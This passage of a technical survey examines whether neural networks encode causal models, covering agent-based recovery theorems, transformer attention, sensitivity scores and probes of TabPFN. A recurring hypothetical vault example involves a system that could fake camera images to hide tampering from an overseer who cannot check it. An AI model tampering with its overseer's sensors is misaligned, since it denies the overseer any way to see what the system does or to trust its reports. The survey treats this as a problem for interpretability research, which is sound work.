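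Suppose the true value of p is 0.35. The chance of at most 6 successes is 42% and the chance of at most 7 is 60%, so an optimal agent switches at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts one half from k and divides by the number of trials, which gives an estimate of 6.5/20 = 0.325. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3 might switch at k = 6, which gives 0.275.

The proof bounds the error for any δ below 1 by

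$$|\hat{p} - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Twenty trials correspond to a depth of 41. For p = 0.35 and δ = 0.3, the bound is 0.13 at that depth and 0.04 at depth 401. The bound eventually becomes small even for an agent that fails often: with δ = 0.9, it is 0.034 at depth 4,001.

The result is weakest for rare transitions. With 20 trials, an optimal agent picks the first option at k = 0 whenever zero successes are more likely than not, which holds for any p below about 3.4%, so its choices are the same for an event that happens 3% of the time and one that never happens. In the vault, a missing diamond behind a faked image has a probability of 1%, and detecting something that rare requires an agent that is competent at much deeper goals.

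Agents whose goals concern only the next step do not need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability. The same choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have identical effects, and the transition probabilities in that world could be anything.

In the experiments, the environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents were trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the maximum depth to 600 lowered the error for the most experienced agents only to 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error stayed low when the average failure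 rate was low.

However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated a table of transition probabilities from its exploration and used that table to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model that the researchers put there, using only the agent's actions, but not that a network trained without an explicit model contains one. The small gain from deeper goals suggests that most of the remaining error was in the agents' own tables.

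Richens and colleagues note that the same proof also covers an agent that is nearly optimal *according to its own model*. In that case, the algorithm returns the agent's model, whether or not it is correct. This version is more relevant to an overseer who wants to learn what a system believes, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently.

### A transition model is not a causal graph

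The 2025 theorem recovers less than its predecessor because it yields only transition probabilities. These give the effects of the agent's own actions but don't necessarily determine how the parts of a state affect each other.

Suppose pressing a button turns on a light and rings a bell with probability 0.8, and otherwise does neither. The light's circuit might trigger the bell, or the bell's circuit might trigger the light. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so any plan that uses only the button works equally well in either. Removing the bulb would show which circuit triggers the other, but the agent can't do that and never has to plan for it.

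Richens and colleagues make this argument in general for variables that change within the same time step. They conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Transition probabilities carry some causal information, since actions are interventions and causes come before their effects. It is an open question how much more a goal-directed agent has to know.

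In the vault example, a system could therefore plan well over long sequences of actions without encoding the arrow from T to C as a separate mechanism. It would have to represent which actions lead to which camera images, but it would need a variable for tampering only if its goals or the interventions it faced depended on tampering.

### Random agents and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent is deterministic and sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options succeeds at least half as often as one that always picks the better option, and its choices give no information about the probabilities.

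Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the agent to choose between r successes in a row (probability $p^r$) and m failures in a row (probability $(1-p)^m$). Repeating this for different r and m gives an estimate of p whose error shrinks like (log n)/n, faster than the original bound of roughly 1/√n.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent must still know the transition probabilities to decide which option is likelier. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it happens to have met the goal, possibly without noticing. As Cifuentes points out, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world if the goals referred only to observations.

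I think that caveat matters a great deal for the vault.

The owner sees only camera images, so she can train and test the system only on goals she can check against those images. The proof requires an agent that does well on goals about D and T themselves, and she can't verify that the system does.

### What a policy cannot determine

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that the assumption of a uniform failure rate can't hold at every depth for an imperfect agent, at least if the agent is deterministic and its choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Such an agent will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal, because small shortfalls compound. For example, an agent that succeeds 99% as often as the best policy on a single step succeeds less than half as often over 69 independent repetitions. The 2025 bound remains correct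 at any fixed depth, but an observer can't make the estimates arbitrarily accurate by giving the same imperfect agent ever deeper goals.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For a failure rate δ below one half and n trials, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{1-2\delta}.$$

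In one of their comparisons with n = 100, this came to 0.67%, while the 2025 bound was 5.31%. They also tried the method in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. These agents, too, planned with explicit models.

The certification step compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. This is reasonable for an engineer with a simulator, but an overseer who hopes to learn something new from the agent has neither.

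Without such a reference, an agent's behaviour can badly mislead the observer. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, its behaviour would count as good under some false model of the world. For example, a system that never guards against tampering may be incompetent, or it may be competent in a world where tampering never happens. It makes the same choices in both cases, so an observer who mistakes an incompetent system for a competent one will wrongly infer that tampering never happens.

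### What the proofs establish

These theorems support the first of the four claims about a network and its graph, that someone can compute the graph from the network's behaviour. The result is surprising because a single decision carries information about relations between variables that the agent never reports on. But the observer has to be able to pose the interventions, and someone who can set X and watch Y could find the arrow from X to Y without any agent.

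The agent is useful when the observer can intervene on variables but can't measure them. Richens and Everitt give the example of two diseases that doctors can cure but not observe directly. A researcher could infer how the diseases are related from how a doctor's pain relief prescriptions change after each treatment. An observer might also describe an intervention to the agent instead of performing it, and record what the agent would do. This is easier, but the guarantee then depends on the agent being right about interventions that nobody has carried out.

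The theorem doesn't establish where or how a network stores the causal model. An agent could place every bet in the earlier table correctly by looking up three switching points, much as the tic-tac-toe program looks up its moves. The full theorem requires good choices under infinitely many mixtures of interventions, and a finite network can't list them all. A compact causal model would be one efficient way to handle them, which is a reason to look for one inside capable networks, but this argument isn't part of the proof. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem does not establish that an agent uses its model to plan.

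The 2024 theorem treats a prediction as a decision whose utility is its accuracy, so it applies to a predictor only if the predictor stays accurate under interventions. The digit classifiers that followed colour instead of shape do not qualify, and neither does the small transformer that reversed causal effects when its input included passive records. The vault's owner may not even be able to test whether her predictor qualifies, because she has no way to enter do(T=1) unless some planned action tampers with the camera.

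A network that fails the condition may still have a causal model. An agent may know its environment well but plan badly, so that its choices reflect only part of what it knows. Richens and colleagues note that in such cases, reading the activations might succeed where their algorithm fails. Ceriscioli lists the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents as an open problem, and suggests that solving it could reveal which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate.

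## Reading a causal graph from a predictor's inputs, outputs and attention

The theorems about agents assume an agent that chooses well under interventions, and most predictors are never tested that way. Researchers can instead train a network only to predict data from a system whose causal graph they know, then look for that graph in the network. They can do this without decoding hidden states, by measuring how sensitive the output is to each input or by examining attention, the mechanism that transformers (the architecture behind most language models) use to move information between positions in a sequence.

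For each position, an attention layer computes weights on that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average the vectors at those positions. If position 5 puts nearly all its weight on position 3, one might draw an arrow from 3 to 5. There is a proof that this gives the right graph for one kind of task.

### A transformer that provably learns the graph

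Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, trained networks on random sequences of symbols. A fixed DAG, which the network never sees, determines which earlier position each position depends on. In the main version, every position has at most one parent. The graph is the same for all sequences, but the way a symbol depends on its parent changes from one sequence to the next:

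1. Draw a random table π, where π(s′|s) is the probability of symbol s′ if the parent's symbol is s.
2. Fill the positions in order. A position with a parent gets a symbol drawn from π, given the parent's symbol. A position without one gets a symbol drawn from μ, the long-run distribution of π.
3. Draw the last symbol uniformly at random. The network has to predict one further symbol, drawn from π given that last symbol.

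The network can estimate π by finding the positions whose parent has the same symbol as the last position, and counting which symbols appear there. To do that, the network must encode each position's parent. Two attention layers are enough to compute the estimate. In the first, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's symbol. In the second, the last position attends to every position whose copied symbol matches its own symbol, and averages the symbols at those positions.

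The proof covers a simplified network with two trainable matrices, one with a score for each pair of positions and one with a score for each pair of symbols. The position scores start at zero, so each position first attends equally to itself and everything before it. Gradient descent adjusts the position scores first and the symbol scores afterwards. In the first stage, it raises the score for position i attending to position j if the following quantity is above its weighted average for position i, apart from a small error:

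$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\ s_i = s')\right] - 1.$$

If j is the parent of i, then $P(s_j = s, s_i = s')$ equals μ(s)π(s′|s), and $g_{ij}$ is the χ² mutual information between the two symbols, a measure of dependence that is zero only when they are independent. For any other earlier position j, Nichani and colleagues show that $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of two mutual informations, the one between i and its parent and the one between i and j. The second is smaller than the first by the data processing inequality, because j is related to i only through i's parent and so can't carry more information about i than the parent does. The parent therefore always has the largest $g_{ij}$.

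Suppose there are two symbols, and each position's symbol matches its parent's with probability 0.9 in half of the sequences and differs from it with probability 0.9 in the other half. The parent's value of g is 0.8² = 0.64 in both kinds of sequence. The grandparent's is 0.512 in the first kind and −0.512 in the second, so it averages to zero. The great-grandparent's is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, in both. The parent's score therefore grows fastest, and by the end of the first stage each position with a parent puts all of its attention on the parent except for a fraction of order 1/T, where T is the length of the sequence.

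The trained attention matrix is then a copy of the graph, with each effect attending to its cause, and the network uses it to make its predictions. The network also predicts well for tables π unlike those in its training data, as long as no transition is too rare.

The proof is for a highly simplified network that has no layers other than attention, is trained on the exact expected loss instead of a finite sample, and has most of its weights fixed at zero in advance. Fixing those weights may not matter much, since Nichani and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained all the weights of a two-layer attention-only transformer.

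The limit of one parent per position is more serious. If a symbol is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, it is independent of each flip separately, so its mutual information with either parent is zero. Nichani and colleagues constructed a network that handles several parents by using one attention head (a separate set of attention weights) for each. When they trained transformers on graphs with two or three parents per position, the transformers converged to this solution. They have no proof for the case of several parents. A proof would have to explain how heads that start out alike come to attend to different parents.

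The network also sees every variable, in an order that agrees with the graph. When the order is known and the graph is a tree, the Chow–Liu algorithm can already recover the graph from pairwise mutual information. Nichani and colleagues point out that gradient descent here mimics a special case of that algorithm.

### Sensitivity to past values

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, proved a more general result for time series. A predictor receives the last L values of every variable and outputs a distribution for the next values. For each variable j and each delay ℓ, define the score gradient energy

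$$H_{j,i}^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t} \mid \text{past})}{\partial X_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right],$$

which measures how strongly the predicted distribution of variable i responds to a small change in the value of j from ℓ steps earlier. The theorem states that this is positive if and only if $X_{j,t-\ell}$ is a direct cause of $X_{i,t}$. It has four main assumptions:

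- **Conditional exogeneity:** hidden variables may exist, but once the recorded causes of the target are known, they are independent of all the other recorded past values.
- **No instantaneous effects:** every cause comes at least one time step before its effect.
- **Window coverage:** the last L steps include all the direct causes.
- **Faithfulness:** no effects cancel exactly.

The result also requires smooth densities and no exact relationships between the inputs. The proof uses the fact that the energy is zero exactly when the target is independent of that past value given all the others. The first three assumptions imply this independence for every past value that isn't a direct cause, and faithfulness rules it out for the direct causes. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the energy is proportional to the average squared derivative of the predicted mean, so a network trained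 to minimise squared error is enough to estimate it.

For example, let air pressure P vary at random from day to day, with variance 1. A barometer responds after one day, with a reading error of variance 0.25, and storms respond after two days:

$$B_t = P_{t-1} + E_t, \qquad S_t = -0.5\,P_{t-2} + N_t.$$

Yesterday's barometer reading, $B_{t-1}$, is correlated with today's storm because both depend on yesterday's pressure. A predictor given the pressure, barometer and storm records gives the barometer no weight, so the average squared derivative is 0.25 for pressure and 0 for the barometer. If nobody recorded the pressure, the best prediction is $-0.4\,B_{t-1}$. The average squared derivative for the barometer then rises to 0.16, and the method draws a false arrow from the barometer to the storm.

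The theorem's assumptions allow arrows only from earlier values to later ones, so time order fixes each arrow's direction and the data just have to determine whether the arrow exists. Direction is usually the hardest part of causal discovery, and passive data could not determine it for the Gaussian pair. The theorem doesn't apply to effects within a single time step. In the vault, tampering changes the image almost at once, so records with one frame per minute would violate the second assumption.

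The theorem is also about the data rather than transformers, since it applies to any model that fits the conditional distribution well. Wang and colleagues found that a simple convolutional network performed about as well as their transformer in many settings. The graph comes from the network's responses to its inputs, which is the first of the four claims in the opening section. It has nodes only for recorded variables, so for the vault's predictor it would connect earlier pixels and actions to later pixels and would not include T.

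### How well the sensitivities recover graphs

A trained network only approximates the true distribution, so none of its sensitivities will be exactly zero. Wang and colleagues estimate them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies each input by a modified gradient that is less noisy than the ordinary one. They average the absolute values over many samples, then keep only the k strongest candidates for each target.

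They compared this method with PCMCI, an earlier version of PCMCI+, and with DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM, which extend NOTEARS and LiNGAM to time series. Each simulated variable had three direct causes on average. The table gives F1 scores, and the systems have 10 variables unless otherwise noted.

| Simulated system | Transformer | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
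| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Neural-network mechanisms, additive noise | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Neural-network mechanisms, non-additive noise | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Linear, 3 hidden variables | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Linear, 5 hidden variables | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Linear, 10 hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

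The transformer is clearly better on large nonlinear systems. But DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM assume linear effects, and PCMCI used a linear test of independence, so their assumptions were wrong for these data. Two nonlinear baselines also did poorly on the neural-network mechanisms, with F1 scores of at most 0.11.

PCMCI's low scores on linear data mostly reflect its threshold. With 100 variables and five delays, PCMCI was wrong about 2,500 of the 50,000 possible arrows, exactly 5%. Its error rate was also very close to 5% with 10, 25 and 50 variables. A test at the 5% significance level produces that many false arrows by chance if it isn't corrected for the number of tests. PCMCI found every true arrow in these systems, so a stricter threshold would probably have raised its score a lot. The transformer had an advantage here, because its scores are consistent with k = 3, the simulator's average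 number of causes.

The top-k rule for choosing arrows also distorts the results for hidden variables. It always reported 30 arrows, but the scores imply that the number of true arrows between the recorded variables fell from about 27 to about 13 as the number of hidden variables rose to ten. The transformer's recall was 1.00 throughout, so it found every true arrow, and with ten hidden variables the rule forced it to add about 17 false ones. No method that reports 30 arrows could have scored higher. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the transformer's decline to its inability to model hidden causes. Hidden causes can create false arrows, as in the barometer example, but this experiment does not measure how often they do.

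Wang and colleagues also tested real measurements of air quality, traffic and medical patients, using a one-layer transformer with a penalty on its gradients. They scored each ranking of candidate arrows by the probability that a true arrow ranks above a false one. The transformer scored 0.87 on air quality, 0.70 on traffic and 0.72 on the medical data, while a plain two-layer network with the same readout scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87. They also tried Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many other time series, on three linear datasets. Without fine-tuning on the data, its forecasts were good but not perfect, and its graphs were worse than with fine-tuning.

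### Reading attention as a causal graph

Attention weights are easier to obtain than sensitivities but are a less reliable guide to influence. Wang and colleagues found that attention in their four-layer transformers revealed little about the true graph, while attention in one-layer transformers was much more accurate. They cite Jain and Wallace, who reported in 2019 that attention weights often don't match the effect of each input on the output. Depth is one reason for the mismatch. After the first layer, the vector at position 3 may contain information from position 1, so a later layer that attends to position 3 may really be using position 1. The size of a weight also doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the information.

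*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) proposed a more elaborate way to read a causal graph from attention. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to GPT models, which are transformers trained to predict the next item (token) in a sequence. The method treats each token as a variable and produces a separate causal graph for each sequence.

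The idea comes from a similarity between two formulas. An attention layer outputs Z = AV, where A contains the attention weights and V has one vector for each token. A linear SCM with direct effects G and noise U has the solution $X = (I-G)^{-1}U$. Rohekar and colleagues match X to Z and U to V. They divide each row of A by its diagonal entry, collected in the matrix D, and set

$$D^{-1}A = (I - G)^{-1} = I + G + G^2 + \dots$$

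The entry in row i and column j on the right sums the effects of j on i along all directed paths, so an attention weight is supposed to measure a total effect, not a direct one. To find the direct effects, the method uses the last layer's attention matrix to compute correlations between tokens, tests for conditional independence, and applies a causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes.

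The 2023 paper includes a theorem that the true graph belongs to the resulting equivalence class. The theorem assumes that an SCM generated each sequence and that the last layer's output for each token identifies that token. The derivation also treats the vectors in V as uncorrelated between tokens, based on the central limit theorem. This step is doubtful, because tokens with similar vectors before the projection will also have similar vectors after it. Such similarities are likely because earlier attention layers mix information between tokens.

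The method can also find structure where the network has learned none. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, as in the network of Nichani and colleagues before training. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^{-1}A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

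This is the matrix of total effects for the chain 1 → 2 → 3 with both weights equal to 1. Uniform attention therefore produces a specific causal graph, so graphs read from attention need independent evidence.

Rohekar and colleagues looked for such evidence in networks trained on real games of chess and Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The training data contained only lists of moves, not the rules. For one short Othello game, the recovered graph correctly showed which earlier moves had made each later move possible. But the main experiments use a confidence score instead of comparing arrows with a known graph. The score is high when the independence tests clearly separate dependent pairs from independent ones.

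On random sequences of legal moves, the networks were more likely to produce a legal next move when this score was high. Removing attention heads with low scores harmed the Othello network less than removing those with high scores. The first result required the full set of independence tests, with which the difference in confidence between legal and illegal predictions was significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. With pairwise correlations alone, it was significant at only one sequence length.

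The pruning experiment is the stronger evidence, because it changes the network and shows that the high-scoring heads matter for its output. Neither result shows that the arrows are correct. Some positions may be easier, with sharper attention and more legal predictions. The confidence score would then predict legality even if the graphs were wrong.

### Predicting orbits without the force law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict accurately also learns the laws behind the data. A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in those positions.

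Under Newton's law, the force on a planet is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance to the sun. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the force, then applied symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, to its outputs. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

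The comparison is not entirely fair, because the comparison model received the masses and the transformer received only positions. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit barely depends on that mass, so the transformer could hardly have inferred it from positions. But the missing masses don't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

The paper's more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, doesn't depend on any single quantity. The researcher invents many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state of the system, fine-tunes the network on each, and examines how it labels new inputs. If the network organises its inputs by the true state, inputs with the same state should get the same label, and inputs with different states should often get different ones. This tests what the network learns easily, whereas a probe on hidden states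 tests what someone can decode from it. For orbits, the labels were linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

In Othello, the state is the board. The pretrained transformer was about as consistent as an untrained one at giving matching labels to move sequences that lead to the same board (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 against 0.84). Networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board, they often got it wrong, but the board they produced still had the correct legal moves. This weakens the evidence from attention in board games, because a network can produce legal moves while tracking only part of the board.

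In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. A linear probe could recover a bin's location from its learned vector only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate locations, a network can hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

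Liu and colleagues therefore trained smaller transformers on single-planet orbits with continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes for two kinds of quantity.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
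| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler did. With only two positions it computes something close to Newton's force, and the arithmetic explains why. For a planet of unit mass at position $r_t$, with a short time step Δt,

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 F(r_t),$$

so an accurate prediction from two positions requires the force term.

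The orbits also show why the theorem about sensitivities excludes exact relationships. Almost any two earlier positions determine a noiseless orbit, so equally accurate networks can rely on different inputs and have different sensitivities. Noise in the inputs makes the problem worse, because a network then predicts better by averaging over many past positions. A graph read from its sensitivities would have arrows from all of them, although the planet's motion depends only on its current position and velocity.

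Liu and colleagues found that the networks with longer histories predicted more accurately, so choosing the network with the lowest error would favour the one that fits ellipses. The study did not repeat the fine-tuning tests of Vafa and colleagues, so it's unknown whether the two-position network would apply its force to new tasks. Liu and colleagues found the force with linear probes only because they already knew what to look for.

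## Decoding a causal graph from a network's hidden states

The linear probes that found Newton's force in the orbit networks are the simplest tool for reading hidden states. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations h at some layer, and labels each input with the true value of the quantity of interest. For a yes-or-no quantity such as T in the vault, a linear probe is the logistic regression

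$$P(T=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only w and b, not the network. If the probe then predicts T correctly on new inputs, the activations contain information about T. The vault's owner has no labels for T, so to train such a probe she would have to create some labelled cases, for instance by faking the camera feed.

Activations usually retain much of the input, so a powerful probe can also succeed by computing the answer from that input, without using anything the network has computed. This risk is greatest when the target is a whole causal graph. AVICI computes graphs from raw tables, so a similar network used as a probe might learn to do the same from any activations that preserve the table.

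### Controls for probes

One control is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does just as well there, the original network's training contributed nothing to the result. But random layers can scramble the input and make the probe's computation harder, so it helps to train a probe on the raw input too.

Another control is to shuffle the labels. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) cites a 2019 result by Hewitt and Liang that probes predict random labels about as accurately as real ones on certain tasks. Such a probe can evidently learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy on the real labels reveals little about the network.

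Researchers can also test the probe on cases absent from its training data, such as a new family of graphs or a new way of phrasing a question. A probe that learned a shortcut specific to its training examples will usually fail this test.

### A graph decoder for TabPFN

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. It takes labelled and unlabelled rows together and fills in the missing labels in a single forward pass. Its developers pretrained it on synthetic tables generated from structural causal models. Pretraining did not require TabPFN to output a graph, but encoding which columns cause which might help it predict, so its hidden states are a natural place to look for a causal graph.

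*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025), a workshop paper from a team that includes researchers at Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, describes a decoder for this purpose. Version 2 of TabPFN turns each cell of the table into a vector of 192 numbers, and its 12 layers update these vectors with information from other rows and columns. The decoder reads them after the fourth layer. It has 30 learned query vectors for each variable, which collect information from the cells through several layers of attention. From these it computes two vectors for each variable i, one for its role as a parent ($v_i$) and one for its role as a child ($u_i$). The probability of the arrow i → j is

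$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v_i \cdot u_j}}.$$

The team trained the decoder with AVICI's loss and a penalty on cycles, and kept TabPFN frozen. Each of the 100,000 training steps used 32 simulated datasets with their true graphs, or 3.2 million in total. The datasets had 4 to 20 variables, linear or smooth nonlinear mechanisms, and no hidden common causes. Three quarters of them contained 100 passive and 100 experimental records, and the rest contained 200 passive records. A flag on each cell marked whether an experimenter had set its value.

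The team tested the decoder on 500 new datasets with 5 to 20 variables, each with 300 passive and 300 experimental records. One of the two scores was the AUROC, the probability that a true arrow ranks above a false one. On this score, the decoder came close to AVICI and beat the older methods GIES, DCDI and IGSP (which searches over orderings of the variables). DCDI ran on only 50 datasets because it is slow. Beating the older methods is weak evidence about TabPFN, because the decoder, unlike them, was trained on data from the same simulator that produced the test data.

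The other score was average precision, which is high when the top of the ranking contains few false arrows. It fell as the graphs grew. Part of the fall is arithmetic and can happen even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose each graph has one arrow per variable, and 80% of the true arrows and 10% of the absent ones score above a cutoff. With 5 variables, there are 5 true arrows among 20 possible ones, so 4 true arrows and an average of 1.5 false ones score above the cutoff, and precision is about 73%. With 20 variables, there are 20 true arrows among 380 possible ones, so 16 true arrows and 36 false ones score above it, and precision is about 31%.

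But AVICI's average precision fell less on the same graphs. The decoder's fell most on graphs with many arrows spread over many variables, and less on sparse graphs or graphs with a few hubs. The team's explanation is that TabPFN's pretraining rewards it for collecting information about one target column, and the relations among the other columns matter less.

### How much of the graph comes from TabPFN

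The team also trained the decoder on three alternatives to the pretrained activations: the activations of a randomly initialised TabPFN, the cell vectors before they enter the first layer, and the activations of a TabPFN fine-tuned to classify worse. The pretrained activations gave the best average precision. So TabPFN's layers compute information that helps to find the graph, and fine-tuning the model to classify worse damages that information.

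However, the decoder is larger than the part of TabPFN it reads. It has 3.6 million of the whole system's 6 million parameters, which leaves about 2.4 million in the frozen part. In another test, the team removed the decoder and passed the query vectors through TabPFN's own layers as if they were extra rows of the table. This version scored lowest of all the decoder designs, and *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* describes the decoder's effect as comparable to the encoder's.

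Decoding worked best from layers 4 to 6 and less well from the first and last layers. The team suggests that the middle layers contain a general representation of the data, while the last ones specialise in the prediction. That may be right, but the decoder has as many layers as the part of TabPFN below it, so a decoder that reads an early layer may do worse partly because it is shallower. This can't explain the decline after layer 6, because the decoders there are deeper.

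A shuffled-label control would add little, because no decoder could memorise random graphs when every training batch is new. Testing on a held-out family of graphs would have been more informative, but the test graphs came from the same five families as the training graphs.

Most plausibly, TabPFN supplies good summaries of which columns help predict which others, and the decoder, trained on millions of correct graphs, turns these summaries into arrows. It is especially likely that the decoder determines the arrows' directions, because the best evidence of direction comes from experimental records, and TabPFN's usual input doesn't include the flags that mark them.

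### Attention in TabPFN

Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, avoided the problem of the powerful decoder by using TabPFN's attention weights directly. They simulated 300 linear and 300 nonlinear systems of 5 to 12 variables each, and used TabPFN v2 to predict the last variable in the causal order (the target). Then they ranked the other variables by how strongly the target's token attended to them. The table gives the AUROC for separating the target's parents from the other variables in the linear systems, with layers numbered from 0.

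| Layer | Classification | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

By the last layer, parents received an average attention weight of 0.276. Indirect causes and unrelated variables both received about 0.076, so the network isn't just attending to every variable that correlates with the target.

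This is strong evidence that TabPFN finds the right predictors, but it doesn't show that TabPFN distinguishes causes from effects. A variable at the end of the causal order has no effects, and its parents are exactly the variables that an ideal predictor needs. Suppose instead that the target is Y in the chain X → Y → W, with all weights and noise variances equal to 1. The best prediction of Y is then (X + W)/2, which depends equally on the cause and the effect, so attention that tracks useful predictors would single out both.

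The attention between the other columns contains much less information about the graph. Single attention heads were close to chance at detecting arrows there. A logistic regression on all six heads had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.68, and did no better in late layers than in the first. This fits the idea that pretraining concentrates on the target column.

*LimiX-2* (2026), which introduces a competing model, compares several tabular models by the causal skeleton (the graph without arrowheads) read from their attention. EXAONE Tabular came second with an F1 of 0.66, while TabPFN-3 and other models that compute attention for groups of columns did much worse. Their lower scores may be due more to the method of reading than to the models, because a single weight for a group can't show which of its columns matters.

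Testing whether attention affects predictions requires changing it, so Li and colleagues added a bias to TabPFN's attention scores that made the target attend more to its known causes. They tested this "attention steering" on 144 simulated systems in which intervening on a variable that doesn't affect the target broke misleading correlations. Steering raised the predictions' AUROC by 0.011 when they chose its strength without knowing the kind of shift in the test data, and by 0.029 when they chose it on data with the same kind of shift. Steering with random graphs produced no gain. Steering attention between the other columns at a fixed moderate strength slightly lowered accuracy.

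So the target's attention does influence the output. But the researchers supplied the graph, and the improvement suggests that TabPFN wasn't already making full use of it. At the same fixed strength, the gain also fell from 0.021 in the older version to 0.003 in TabPFN v2.5. On real data from patients with spinal cord injuries, steering produced no reliable improvement.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, disabled single attention heads in TabPFN-2.5 on two artificial regression tasks. The target was ab + c for three random inputs in one task and the square of the sum of 50 inputs in the other. The same head mattered most in both, but its effect peaked in layer 0, the first, on the simpler task and in layer 16, the second to last, on the harder one. Another head in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, yet disabling it had almost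 no effect, so concentrated attention alone does not show that the network needs a head.

Large effects are not always informative either. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that making the attention in layer 9 of TabPFN v2 uniform over the training rows cut accuracy from 0.874 to 0.488, about the same as always guessing the most common class. But disabling the non-attention part of any layer reduced accuracy by a similar amount. These experiments identify computations that TabPFN depends on, but they don't show that any of them encodes a graph of the table's variables.

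### Hidden states of a robot's world

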